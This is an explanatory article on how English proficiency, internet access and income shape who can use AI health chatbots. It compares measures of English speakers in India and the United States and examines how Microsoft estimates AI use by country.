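# English proficiency and access to language-based AI health tools

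## Language-based health tools and the dominance of English

A language-based health tool is software that takes or gives health information in words. The best-known kind is the chatbot that answers patients' questions, and hundreds of millions of people ask one about their health every week. Users have to share a language with the tool, and most of these tools work best in English. English proficiency, meaning how well someone understands, speaks, reads and writes English, therefore affects who can use them and how good the advice is. Access also depends on having a phone, an internet connection and sometimes a paid subscription. People with low English proficiency often lack these things too, which makes the effect of language hard to isolate.

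Much of the evidence on language and access concerns AI use in general, because researchers have measured it much more often than the use of AI for health. Findings about who uses chatbots for schoolwork, for example, may apply only partly to health.

### Kinds of tool

Patient chatbots answer questions in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a feature that lets users connect their medical records and the data from their phone's health app, then ask how a new lab result compares with earlier ones or what to raise at their next appointment.

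A symptom checker is narrower than a general chatbot. The user enters symptoms, and the software returns possible causes or advice on whether to see a doctor. WebMD's Symptom Checker, which is much older than ChatGPT, uses forms and lists. The boundary between the two kinds of tool has blurred because people now ask general chatbots the same questions. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 25% reported using chatbots to figure out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Someone using a fixed list of symptoms only has to recognise words, which a publisher can translate once, while someone using a chatbot has to describe the complaint and follow the questions that come back.

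Clinical assistants are used by health professionals, and patients may never see the software, so it is mostly the clinician's English that matters. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools that hospitals and insurers can use to sort patients' messages by urgency or to check a patient's record against an insurer's rules before a treatment goes ahead. Two in five US health professionals, including nurses and pharmacists, already use generative AI weekly, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 40 million daily users for health advice*.

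Translation tools help people who don't share a language exchange health information. For example, a nurse might use Google Translate to translate discharge instructions for a patient who reads only Vietnamese. These are the only language-based health tools built solely for this purpose, though general chatbots can also translate.

### How many people use AI for health

The largest figures come from the companies, and some are daily while others are weekly. In January 2026, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) first published OpenAI's estimates that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information and that health care makes up over 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gave a figure of over 230 million people a week. The two figures are consistent if the typical person asks on slightly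 more than one day a week. By July the weekly figure had passed 300 million, a rise of about 30% since January.

Counting questions rather than people, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Copilot Health* that Microsoft's consumer products receive over 50 million health questions a day. Google reports over a billion a day on its search engine, but that includes ordinary web searches, so it is a poor measure of AI use. Neither worldwide total is broken down by language.

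Surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of US adults use AI for health information, although they asked different questions at different times. Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. West Health (2026), working with the polling company Gallup, found in the last three months of 2025 that one in four US adults, or over 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. Digital Watch repeats a much higher figure from OpenAI, three in five US adults within three months. That figure may come from the survey of ChatGPT users that Axios describes, in which case it doesn't represent all US adults.

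The best recent source for countries outside the United States is a survey by the communications firm Edelman (2026), which polled about 16,000 people online in 16 countries in February and March. It found that 35% use AI to manage their health or make health decisions. The 16 countries include India, Indonesia and Brazil, but no low-income country and only one in Africa (South Africa), so the worldwide figure is probably lower.

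Some of these users have few alternatives. Among the AI users Edelman surveyed, 68% use AI when they can't reach a health professional. In a KFF poll of March 2026, 19% of people who had used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. A tool that works badly in someone's language does that person more harm when no doctor is available to correct it.

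### The products of 2026

The main AI companies built dedicated health products on this habit during 2026. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January and gave it to a small group of early users, then began a wider release to adults in the United States on 23 July. Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). That launch also let paying US subscribers connect their own health records. The same month, Amazon's primary-care business, One Medical, released Health AI, an assistant that answers health questions, books appointments and manages medications, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*.

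Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on 12 March. It released a preview to US subscribers to its office software on 29 May (Microsoft, *Copilot Health*, 2026). Google began the full release of its Health Coach, which advises on fitness, sleep and general wellness, on 19 May, and charges ₹99 a month for it in India.

The United States was the home market for most of these tools. The medical-record connections in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft products all draw on US providers, so users in other countries get a reduced version even if their English is perfect.

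### Three senses of "English-centric"

People call a tool English-centric for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

The simplest barrier is a tool offered only in English. Gross and colleagues, for example, announced that Copilot Health was "launching first in English in the United States", with more languages to come. This limit can be temporary. In February 2026 Google extended its coach from the United States to countries including the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, in English, and in April it added 28 languages and regional variants, including Hindi. The April list includes Estonian, which has about a million speakers, but not Bengali, which has more than two hundred million. Google evidently does not choose languages by number of speakers alone, and the number of likely subscribers may matter more. Even after the expansion, Google warns that some content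 in the paid plan "may be in English only".

A tool can also accept many languages even though its developers trained it mostly on English text. Google's conversational search, AI Mode, works in more than 90 languages, according to PPC Land's *One billion health questions a day*. Someone can ask a question in Hindi and get an answer in Hindi, but the model learned from text that contains little Hindi, and models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training text.

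Developers get most of their training text from the web, where nearly half of the content is in English, though only about 5% of the world's people speak English as their first language. English is so common online partly because the web grew up in the United States, and because scientists of all nations publish in English, as do many companies that want foreign customers. Speakers of many other languages use them mainly in conversation, and people without an internet connection write nothing online. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) uses the field's usual terms, calling languages that are common online "high-resource" and those that are rarer online, and therefore rarer in training data, "low-resource".

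Developers can partly correct for this by choosing their text. Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, give the make-up of two collections. ROOTS, a general collection in 46 languages, is 30% English, 16% Chinese and 13% French. Its builders set out to make it multilingual, and its English share is well below that of the web. Measured in bytes, it still has only about 5% as much Hindi text as English, and about 4% as much Bengali. These figures overstate the amount of Hindi and Bengali relative to English, because a letter in either script takes three bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one.

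Medical text covers a narrower range of languages. Han and colleagues describe MMedC, a medical text collection in six languages. It is 41% English and contains no Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Portuguese. A model can still answer a medical question in Hindi using what it learned in English, and often does so well, but it has had very little direct training on Hindi medical text.

Finally, English can dominate because a company designs a tool around English speakers and tests it on them, whatever languages the finished product accepts. In a 2026 commentary, Ahmed and Othman criticise the new health chatbots as products for high-income markets, with little cultural adaptation and too little support beyond the dominant world languages. The record is more mixed. OpenAI took feedback from more than 260 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries, and Microsoft consulted over 230 physicians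 from more than 24. However, physicians can't stand in for patients, and a doctor who has practised in Dhaka may well write feedback in English. The patient-side partners Microsoft named were AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Health Council, an umbrella body for US patient groups. The complaint therefore looks stronger for the users these companies consulted than for the doctors.

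Translating the menus addresses only the first problem. More training text in Bengali would help with the second. Testing the tool with Bengali speakers is needed to find the third, such as when they describe chest pain in words the designers did not anticipate.

### Health inequity

A health difference is any measurable gap in health between groups. Old people have more heart disease than young people, and skiers break more legs than non-skiers, but few would call either gap unjust. A health inequity is a difference between social groups that is avoidable and unfair. This definition comes largely from Margaret Whitehead, a British public-health researcher who set it out for the World Health Organization around 1990.

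Whether a gap in health is avoidable and unfair has to be argued case by case. Suppose two people in one city have the same chest pain. One reads English, asks a chatbot, learns that the pain is urgent and gets to hospital in time. The other can't use the chatbot because he doesn't read English, so he waits. The gap was avoidable if the company could have offered the tool in his language at a reasonable cost, or if a clinic could have given him the same advice another way. It is unfair, on the usual view, because nobody chooses a mother tongue and learning English as an adult takes years. This argument doesn't apply to someone who speaks English well but prefers not to discuss her health with a chatbot, even if she also arrives late.

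Unequal access to a health tool creates a health inequity only if the tool affects health. People who can't get the tool lose nothing if its advice is useless, and they are better off without it if its advice is dangerous. Han and colleagues warn that unequal performance across languages risks reinforcing existing inequities in health care. Their evidence is the accuracy of models on medical licensing questions, which makes the risk plausible but does not measure health outcomes.

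### Three levels of digital divide

Internet scholars drew the same distinction. In the late 1990s they began to use "digital divide" for unequal access to computers and the internet. Daepp and Slaughter summarise later work that split the divide into levels.

The first-level divide is in access to the device, the connection and the product. US survey results partly conflict on this divide for health chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health, whereas KFF found that about three in ten adults at each income level use AI for health monthly. Pew counted anyone who ever uses chatbots for health, which may explain part of the difference.

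The second-level divide is the difference in use and skill among people who already have access. Early studies of the internet found that educated users spent more of their time on email, news and looking things up, while less educated users spent more of theirs on social media. Language also affects use. Early users in Egypt who found little online in their own language could do less with the same connection. Daepp and Slaughter report a similar pattern for AI in general. In 2024 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot, English was strongly over-represented among users in Asian and African countries. Many of these users were probably working in a second language, which could lead them to leave out important details when asking about their health.

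The third-level divide is about outcomes, meaning who benefits from a technology and who is harmed by it. Almost none of the 2026 figures measure outcomes. The figure of 300 million weekly users measures access and use. Pew Research Center asked chatbot health users how helpful the information was, and 47% called it extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful, but people can be satisfied with wrong advice. Researchers would have to follow patients who speak different languages, with and without the tool, and compare what happened to them to find a third-level divide in health.

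## Who counts as an English speaker

Estimates of how many people an English-centric tool serves depend on who counts as an English speaker, and the usual definitions give very different answers. Governments and economists created most of these definitions to plan schools or explain wages, not to find out whether a person could describe a rash to a chatbot and understand the reply.

### Definitions in use

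The narrowest definition counts only people whose mother tongue is English. According to the Census of India's *Language* (2018), enumerators record the language a person's mother spoke to them in childhood and must accept the respondent's answer. That answer reflects a person's family more than their present ability. By this definition, a cardiologist in Chennai who grew up with Tamil, trained in English and writes all her notes in English is a Tamil speaker.

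Many censuses also ask what other languages a person knows. This counts the cardiologist, but also a shopkeeper with just enough English to sell a phone charger to a tourist, and the published totals don't distinguish between them. The totals also depend on how many languages people can list and how the census treats children. India's 1981 census had room for only one second language, so it probably missed many multilingual people, according to Country Studies. Someone who spoke Marathi at home and Hindi at work might not have listed English. The 2001 census treated every child aged five or under as knowing only their mother tongue, according to a note to *Population by Bilingualism, Trilingualism, Age and Sex, Census 2001*.

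Survey researchers can instead ask how well people speak. The India Human Development Survey separates people who converse in English fluently, a little or not at all. This is more informative than a list of languages, though people may differ in what they call fluent. IHDS (2020) describes a separate question on whether each household member could read and write a sentence, which 68% of people aged seven and over could do in 2005. Neither question covers reading English, typing or medical words.

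A country's official language is the weakest guide to who speaks English, because it shows only what language the government works in. English is an official language of India's federal government, but most Indians don't speak it. The Trump administration made English the official language of the United States, which did not change how well anyone there speaks it. The practical effect may be fewer translation services, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Researchers who label whole countries "English-speaking" because of their official language can therefore misjudge how many people there speak English.

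### Estimates for India

India has very few native speakers of English but many people who learned some at school, so its count of English speakers depends heavily on the definition used.

In India's 2011 census, 259,678 of 1,210,854,977 people gave English as their mother tongue, which is 0.02%. Some sources print 0.2%. *The Returns to English-Language Skills in India* (Azam, Chin and Prakash, 2013) gives that figure for the 2001 census, but the census table lists 226,449 speakers, which is also 0.02%. Country Studies makes the same kind of error for 1981, reporting 202,400 people as 0.3% of the population instead of 0.03%. In a population of 1.4 billion, the misplaced decimal point would turn 300,000 native speakers into 2.8 million.

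The 2011 total is far larger when it includes people who speak English as a second or third language. Ploscaru's *How Many People in India Speak English?* gives a total of 128.5 million, including 82.7 million second-language speakers and 45.6 million third-language speakers. She reports this as 10.2% of the population, but the correct figure is 10.6%. Open's *The India We Miss* notes that officials released the detailed language tables only in 2018. India postponed the census due in 2021, so these are still the latest census figures.

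Azam and colleagues used the 2005 round of the India Human Development Survey, which covers about 122,000 adults aged 18 to 65, and found that 3.8% could converse fluently in English and another 16.2% a little. The lowest recent estimate comes from a 2019 survey by the Lok Foundation and Oxford University, in which about 6% spoke English. Statista's *Share of English speakers by region India 2019* (2019), which probably uses the same survey, gives the question as "Do you speak English?"

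Applied to a population of 1.4 billion, the shares come out like this:

| Measure | Source of the share | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| English is the mother tongue | 2011 census | 0.02% | 300,000 |
| Converses fluently | 2005 survey, ages 18 to 65 | 3.8% | 53 million |
| Answers yes to "Do you speak English?" | 2019 survey | about 6% | 84 million |
| English is a first, second or third language | 2011 census | 10.6% | 149 million |
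| Converses at least a little | 2005 survey, ages 18 to 65 | 20.0% | 280 million |

The highest estimate is more than 900 times the lowest. Without the mother-tongue figure, which is useless for this purpose, the estimates still differ about fivefold.

The 280 million figure is too high as a count of adults because it comes from applying a share found among people aged 18 to 65 to the whole population, including babies. That age group makes up roughly 63% of Indians, so the number of working-age adults who speak at least a little English would be closer to 175 million, and the number who are fluent closer to 33 million. Counting teenagers and people over 65 would raise both numbers.

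Differences in the questions asked explain the drop from 20% in 2005 to 10.6% in 2011 and 6% in 2019 better than a decline in proficiency does, though Shankar IAS Parliament's *Educational Language Policy*, a page for civil-service candidates, presents the last two figures as evidence of decline. Someone with a few phrases of English could choose "a little" in 2005 but had to choose yes or no in 2019, and many such people would have said no. English ability has probably risen. In 2005, 25% of adults aged 18 to 35 had some English, against 13% of those aged 51 to 65. Part of that gap may be older people forgetting what they learned at school, as Azam and colleagues note, but older people also had less schooling.

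Newer figures are scarce. Interviewers for the third round of the India Human Development Survey visited 47,473 households between 2022 and 2024. NCAER's *The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (2026) summarises the first results, which cover phones and internet use, and researchers were still cleaning the data in July 2026. *Indianisation of English as a Language* (Vishal, 2025) reports that 72% of Indian men and 83% of women speak no English, but these figures may well come from the 2005 survey, which gives 74% and 86% for working-age adults.

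Other researchers have tried to avoid self-rating. Newspaper readership is an old test of whether people are comfortable in a language, and ThePrint (2018) reports that 28 million Indians, or about 2% of the population, read English newspapers in 2017. This misses people who read English well but get their news in Hindi. Language-test scores cover only those who sit the test. The language company EF gave Rajasthan 544 points out of 800 in 2024, well above the Indian average of 490, though only 4.6% of people there speak English. Delhi, where about a third do, scored 406. Having English lessons at school is also a poor proxy for knowing the language. Azam and colleagues cite an experiment in Indian primary schools in which only 10% of second and third graders could initially pick out the picture matching an English word from their own curriculum.

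Graddol (2010), in *English Next India*, a book for the British Council, called it "impossible" to estimate how many people in India speak English and asked for surveys of actual proficiency. A single number still seems impossible to estimate, but a range is possible. The range is also more useful for health tools, because different tools require different levels of English.

### Limited English proficiency in the United States

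The United States counts people with limited English proficiency (LEP) rather than English speakers. KFF puts their number at 28.5 million in 2024, or 9% of people aged five and over, up from 25.7 million (8%) in 2021. Spanish is the main language of 63% of them and Chinese of another 7%, so adding good Spanish support to a tool would help far more of these people than adding any other language.

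The US federal definition of limited English proficiency (LEP) covers a limited ability to read, write, speak or understand English, but the number of people with LEP comes from a household survey whose only question about English ability is about speaking. People who speak another language at home choose from "very well", "well", "not well" and "not at all", and anyone below "very well" counts as having LEP, even those who speak English "well". This standard is much stricter than the Indian ones. The 20% of Indian adults with English ability include people who converse "a little". If "fluently" in the Indian survey means roughly what "very well" means in the American one, about 96% of working-age Indians had LEP by the US standard in 2005.

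People who speak only English at home are not asked how well they speak it, so LEP figures leave out native speakers who can't follow a medicine leaflet. The people counted as LEP differ widely in how much language affects their care. In KFF's 2023 survey, half of adults with LEP said that language had got in the way of their care at least once in the previous three years. 34% had difficulty filling out forms, and 27% had difficulty filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. Some of those who reported no barrier had clinicians who spoke their language, but 40% of patients who had such clinicians for fewer than half their visits also reported none. These patients may have had an interpreter or a bilingual relative, or known enough English for a clinic.

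### Everyday English and distress

People can also speak English well enough for most purposes but not for discussing their health. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people around the world who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. Participants often felt they had to use English because the chatbots handled it best, even when they could talk about distress more easily in another language.

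One participant, whom the researchers call Firuza, is a 23-year-old Central Asian woman living in South Korea. English is her second language, and she found she could express her mental health experiences more authentically in Russian. A census taker would record her as knowing English, and she might well rate her own conversation as fluent. None of the definitions would capture her difficulty, because it is specific to talking about her mental health.

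Mina, a 22-year-old Korean, wanted her parents to try ChatGPT for mental health support, but said she could "only recommend it to those who are fluent in English". When she wrote in Korean, the replies read like translations. Her standard is about as strict as the American one. Applied to India, it would include the 53 million people in the table and exclude the 227 million who can converse only a little in English.

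The chatbots in these interviews were early ones, and current models write much better Korean, so Mina might not need her rule today. Firuza would have the same difficulty with any product launched only in English, however good the model. With only 21 participants, the study can't show how common the problem is. Because all of them already used chatbots, it also couldn't include anyone whom language had kept from using them at all.

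Distress is probably an extreme case. Asking whether two medicines are safe together takes only their names and a few simple words. Describing pain is harder, because a doctor may draw different conclusions from "burning", "tight" and "dull", and people don't learn these words by selling phone chargers.

### Which measure suits which tool

To use a text chatbot that works only in English, a person must be able to read a few paragraphs of advice and type an account of the problem. No national figure for India or the United States measures this directly. The best substitute is self-rated conversational ability, reported by level, with the fluent share as a cautious estimate and the share who speak "at least a little" as a ceiling. For simple factual questions, the true share may be fairly near the ceiling, since chatbots cope with bad spelling and can repeat an answer in plainer English. In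 India, people may also read English better than they speak it, because it was long what Graddol calls a "library language". For open descriptions of symptoms or distress, the fluent share is the safer estimate. Researchers could improve on both estimates by giving people a short piece of health advice in English and asking what they would do next.

The conversation question fits a voice tool better, because the person has to speak and listen, but it doesn't measure whether the software recognizes their speech. Farah, a participant in Song and colleagues' study who lives in Switzerland, found that voice features rarely recognized her accented speech. Mother tongue is a bad measure of ability, but it is useful here because it helps predict accent. A developer could record both conversational ability and mother tongue, then measure the error rate separately for, say, Tamil and Punjabi speakers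 who all call themselves fluent. Because a voice tool doesn't require reading, some people who could never use a text chatbot could use it.

For a clinical assistant, the clinician's English matters most, so the national share of English speakers is nearly irrelevant. A measure of professional English would be better, and a degree is an imperfect stand-in for it. Azam and colleagues report that 35% of Indian graduates were fluent in English in 2005 and 53% spoke a little, and that many students outside science and engineering take their courses in Hindi or a state language. Doctors are likely to speak better English than the average graduate, and village health workers worse. The patient's proficiency also matters when the assistant drafts something for the patient to take home. Limited English proficiency (LEP) is a reasonable warning sign in that case, since 30% of US adults with LEP had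 trouble understanding a provider's instructions.

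## Number of English speakers versus share of the population

Once researchers have decided who counts as an English speaker, they can report either the total number of English speakers or the share of the population who speak English. A country can rank near the top on one measure and near the bottom on the other.

### A large country and a small one

Suppose a large country and a small one have these figures, which are close to those for India and the Netherlands (though estimates for India vary widely):

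| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,400 million | 18 million |
| Share who speak English | 10% | 90% |
| Headcount | 140 million | 16.2 million |
| People without English | 1,260 million | 1.8 million |

The large country has almost nine times as many English speakers as the small one, but only about 10% of its people speak English, compared with about 90% in the small country. It also has 700 times as many people who don't speak English. A company that launched an English-only symptom checker in both countries would probably gain most of its users in the large one, even though about 90% of people there couldn't use it.

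Real figures on general AI use show the same contrast between the number of users and their share of the population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.6% of working-age people in India and 42.1% in the Netherlands used generative AI in early 2026. That comes to about 170 million and 5 million users, respectively.

Microsoft also reports that in the same quarter 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, meaning the richer countries, used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South and 17.8% worldwide. These percentages imply that about 80% of the world's working-age people, and nearly 70% of its working-age AI users, live in the South. The South therefore has more users than the North, even though a smaller share of its working-age people use AI.

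### Why share measures access

Only about 10% of India's 1.4 billion people speak English, according to *AI's English Problem* (Kumar and Mukherjee, 2026), written by two consultants to Bhashini, the Indian government's language-AI programme. They write that most global AI models are trained in English, and they reject the view that, with an estimated 1.5 to 2 billion English speakers worldwide, "this guarantees reach".

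Reach here means the share of a tool's intended users who can use it. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and the 1.5 to 2 billion who speak English make up 18% to 24% of them. An English-only tool meant for everyone could therefore have a large audience, but at least three in four people, or more than 6 billion, could not use it.

The argument for measuring access by the share of people who speak English, rather than their number, is that access belongs to individuals. A woman with chest pain has access to a chatbot if she can use it when she needs it, regardless of how many of her compatriots can. If so, the natural measure of a group's access is the fraction of its members who have it. For an English-only tool, that fraction can't be larger than the share who speak English. The number of speakers alone doesn't set this limit, because it grows with the population even if each person's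 chance of speaking English stays the same.

The share of a population that speaks English is a better measure of access than the number of speakers, which depends on the size of the country. If two countries merged, each with 50 million people and 5 million English speakers, the new country would have 10 million English speakers, twice as many as either had before. The share would still be 10%, and nobody would be able to use a tool that they couldn't use before the merger.

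The weakest premise is that each user needs to know English, because a nurse or daughter who speaks it can ask a question for someone who doesn't. The share of the population that speaks English is therefore an upper limit only on direct use.

The share of a population that speaks English sets a ceiling on use only for tools that work solely in English. In India, 17.6% of working-age people use AI, while only 10.6% of the whole population reported speaking any English in the 2011 census. Some AI users may be typing in Hindi or Tamil, or the census figure may be too low for working-age people today. Either way, the English-speaking share is not a reliable forecast of how many people will use AI.

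### What headcount is good for

The number of English speakers is the right measure of total benefit. Suppose an English-only tool saves everyone who can use it one clinic visit a year. It would save 140 million visits in the large country and 16.2 million in the small one. A charity that wanted to do the most good and could afford to launch in only one country should choose the large one, even though a low share of its people speak English.

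This is a good reason both to launch there and to translate the tool. If half of the 1,260 million people without English shared another language, a version in that language could serve up to 630 million more people, 4.5 times the number of English speakers. The calculation also assumes that every user gains equally. If English speakers are more likely to have a doctor already, they probably gain less from a chatbot than people who don't speak English would.

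Companies care about the number of English speakers because their income depends on how many customers pay. If 1% of English speakers subscribed, a company would have 1.4 million customers in the large country and 162,000 in the small one. A company may therefore never launch a tool in a country with few likely customers, however well people there speak English. Once a tool does launch, the share of people who speak English limits how much of the population can use it.

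A national share hides differences between regions and classes. In the large country, 200 million people might live in cities where 40% speak English, and 1,200 million in towns and villages where 5% do. The national share would be 10%, which describes neither group. India has this problem, with English far more common in Delhi than in Rajasthan. But the headcount of 140 million hides the same split. The solution is to calculate the share for smaller groups. A state health department needs the share for its state, and a clinic that wants to recommend a chatbot needs the share among its own patients.

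### From share to reach

People also need an internet connection to use most of these tools. Suppose that 60% of the people in the large country are online and 10% speak English. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that an English-only tool reaches 6% of the population. That is correct only if English speakers are online at the same rate as everyone else. The general formula is:

reach = share who speak English × fraction of English speakers who are online

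If 10% of a population speaks English and six in ten of those speakers are online, an English-language health tool can reach 6% of the population. If all of them are online, it can reach 10%. In most countries where English is a second language, reach is probably nearer the higher figure, because people who learned English also tend to have the money and schooling that get people online. In a country of 1.4 billion, the difference between 6% and 10% is 56 million people.

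The two answers also have different policy implications. If English speakers are online at the average rate, connecting the 40% of the population who are offline would raise the tool's reach from 6% to 10%. If all English speakers are already online, connecting the offline population would add no users, because none of them could read the tool. In both cases, translating the tool into everyone's language would let it reach all 60% who are online.

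Multiplying the share of people online by the share who speak English causes less error when both percentages are high. If 95% of people in the small country are online and 90% speak English, the product is 85.5%, and the true share who do both must be between 85% and 90%. The error matters most in poor countries, where reach is lowest and good data are scarcest.

Multiplying published percentages can exclude the same people twice. Microsoft presents AI use as the last of several steps. In the Global South, 88.9% of people have electricity, 65.7% have internet access, 48.2% have digital skills and 15.4% of working-age people use AI. The 65.7% already excludes nearly everyone without electricity, so multiplying it by 88.9% would exclude them again and wrongly lower the share of people with internet access to 58%.

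People who are online may still be unable to afford a long conversation with a chatbot. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank article by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), reports that a 5 GB mobile data package in poorer countries costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget. Typed messages use very little data, so the cost probably matters more for voice tools and for sending photographs of a rash.

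### How Microsoft calculates AI User Share

AI User Share, the measure behind Microsoft's country figures, is an estimate of the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI tools. It covers all uses of AI and doesn't separate health. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the basic formula:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

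The estimates are based on visits to 19 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share their usage records. They exclude people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. Where unusually few owners share their records, as in parts of Europe, the country's figure is blended with the global average.

The next step is to estimate the share of people who have a computer or tablet by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market, and then by the working-age population. The results are rescaled so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 10%, and countries at or above the 90th percentile get about 100%. The 10% minimum keeps the estimates for the poorest countries from being unrealistically low, but it means those estimates rest partly on an assumption.

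Finally, Misra and colleagues add phone users, assuming that people use AI on phones and computers in the same ratio as they use the web. Suppose 30% of a country's Microsoft users use AI and 40% of people have a computer. Then 12% of people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, 18% use AI on a phone. The two figures add up to 30%, but this counts people who do both twice. To correct for this, they treat the two habits as independent and subtract 12% × 18%, or about 2%, which gives 28%.

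This is the same shortcut as multiplying internet access by English proficiency, but it has the opposite effect. Someone who uses AI on a computer is more likely than average to use it on a phone too, so the overlap is larger than estimated and the total is smaller. If all the computer users in the example also used AI on their phones, the total would be 18%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to be slight.

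For poor countries, a bigger concern is that AI User Share uses a small group of computer owners to represent everyone with a phone. Computer owners there are probably richer and better at English than other internet users, so the estimates may be too high in the countries where language matters most.

Countries rank very differently by number of AI users than by the share of people using AI. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had more than 195 million AI users in 2025, the most of any country, but it ranked only 69th by share in early 2026. The United States had many users in late 2025 but ranked 24th by share, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) that the worldwide share had risen to 18.8% by the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South.

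### Changing the denominator

Misra and colleagues also calculated AI use among people with internet access, by dividing each country's AI User Share by the percentage of its population online. Some countries look quite different as a result. These are their figures for the first half of 2025:

| Country | AI users among working-age people | AI users among connected people |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 12% | 34% |
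| Pakistan | 10% | 33% |
| India | 14% | 20% |
| United States | 26% | 28% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 37% |

Zambia's rate of AI use is less than half the American rate among working-age people but higher among internet users. Misra and colleagues found the same pattern across the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with usable national data. On average, 9% of working-age people and 23% of internet users in these countries used AI, compared with 20% of internet users in the other countries. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is internet access, and that people in these countries want AI once they are online.

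The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Zambians who are already online are not a random sample of the population, and those who come online later may have less schooling and speak less English. Misra and colleagues themselves warn that new users may differ from early ones.

The connected figures are probably too high as well, because the percentage online covers the whole population, including small children, while AI User Share covers only ages 15 to 64. If 45% of working-age Zambians were online, instead of the 34% used in the calculation, the connected figure would fall from 34% to 26%.

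The method breaks down where a country has too little data of its own. Misra and colleagues then use a regional average, so Uganda has the same 6% AI use rate as Burundi and Somalia. Dividing that by the very low share of Ugandans who are online gives an AI use rate of 66% among connected Ugandans, which is higher than Singapore's 61% and not credible.

Mahler and colleagues also divide by internet users but get a much bleaker result. In May 2025, people in high-income countries made nearly 50 times as many visits to ChatGPT per internet user as people in low-income countries. The results differ partly because Mahler and colleagues count visits, so one person who opens ChatGPT every hour outweighs many who try it once a month. They also count only ChatGPT, and DeepSeek is unusually popular in Africa. Those differences might not explain a 50-fold gap, which is another reason to suspect that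 Microsoft's estimates for the poorest countries are too high.

### Which denominator suits health

Dividing by internet users is useful for a company that wants to know whether people who could open its tool actually do. It is a poor measure of access to health advice because it leaves out everyone who is offline. The share can also fall when nobody has lost access. If 10% of a country speaks English and all of them are online, an English-only tool reaches 17% of internet users when 60% of the country is online. When 80% of the country is online, the tool reaches only 12.5% of internet users, though the same people can use it.

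The working-age population is a sensible denominator for studying AI at work. Misra and colleagues defend it partly by citing a 2024 finding that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. But in studies of health tools, it leaves out many of the people who need the most care. Dividing by the total population includes them and allows fair comparisons between countries, though it also counts babies, for whom the parents' English matters.

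The best denominator for a health tool is usually the people who need the care it offers. Suppose that in the large country 10% of English speakers and 20% of everyone else fall ill in a given year. That makes 14 million patients who speak English and 252 million who don't, so an English-only tool could serve at most about 5% of patients, about half the national share. A similar gap is likely in India, where older people need more care and are less likely to know English. By contrast, a contraception chatbot for university students would reach a larger share of its intended users than the national figure suggests.

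Calculating this figure requires data on illness, internet use and English from the same people. Using percentages from three different surveys would mean multiplying them again, with the same problem as before. The latest round of the India Human Development Survey, which also asks about health, may be the best chance of calculating the figure for India.

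## English proficiency and socio-economic status

Where English is a second language, people who speak it usually have more money and schooling than those who don't. Researchers call this a socio-economic gradient, meaning a steady rise or fall of a trait with wealth, schooling or social rank. If the gradient is steep, an English-only health tool will mostly reach people who already have other ways of getting advice. Nearly all the evidence on the gradient concerns schools and wages, and very little covers health or the use of AI.

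### The gradient in India

The 2005 India Human Development Survey asked the same people about their English, schooling, caste and earnings, so it is still more useful for this purpose than newer surveys that asked only about language. Azam and colleagues broke down the answers of adults aged 18 to 65:

| Group | Converses fluently | Converses at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 35.3% | 88.5% |
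| 10 to 14 years of schooling | 6.0% | 55.5% |
| 5 to 9 years | 0.5% | 10.8% |
| 1 to 4 years | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| No schooling | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cities | 9.0% | 34.8% |
| Villages | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Men | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Women | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Higher castes | 7.6% | 33.6% |
| Other Backward Classes | 2.9% | 17.6% |
| Scheduled castes | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Scheduled tribes | 2.5% | 10.9% |

Indian law recognises the scheduled castes, once called untouchables, and the scheduled tribes as the most disadvantaged groups. The Other Backward Classes are a large set of castes between these groups and the higher castes.

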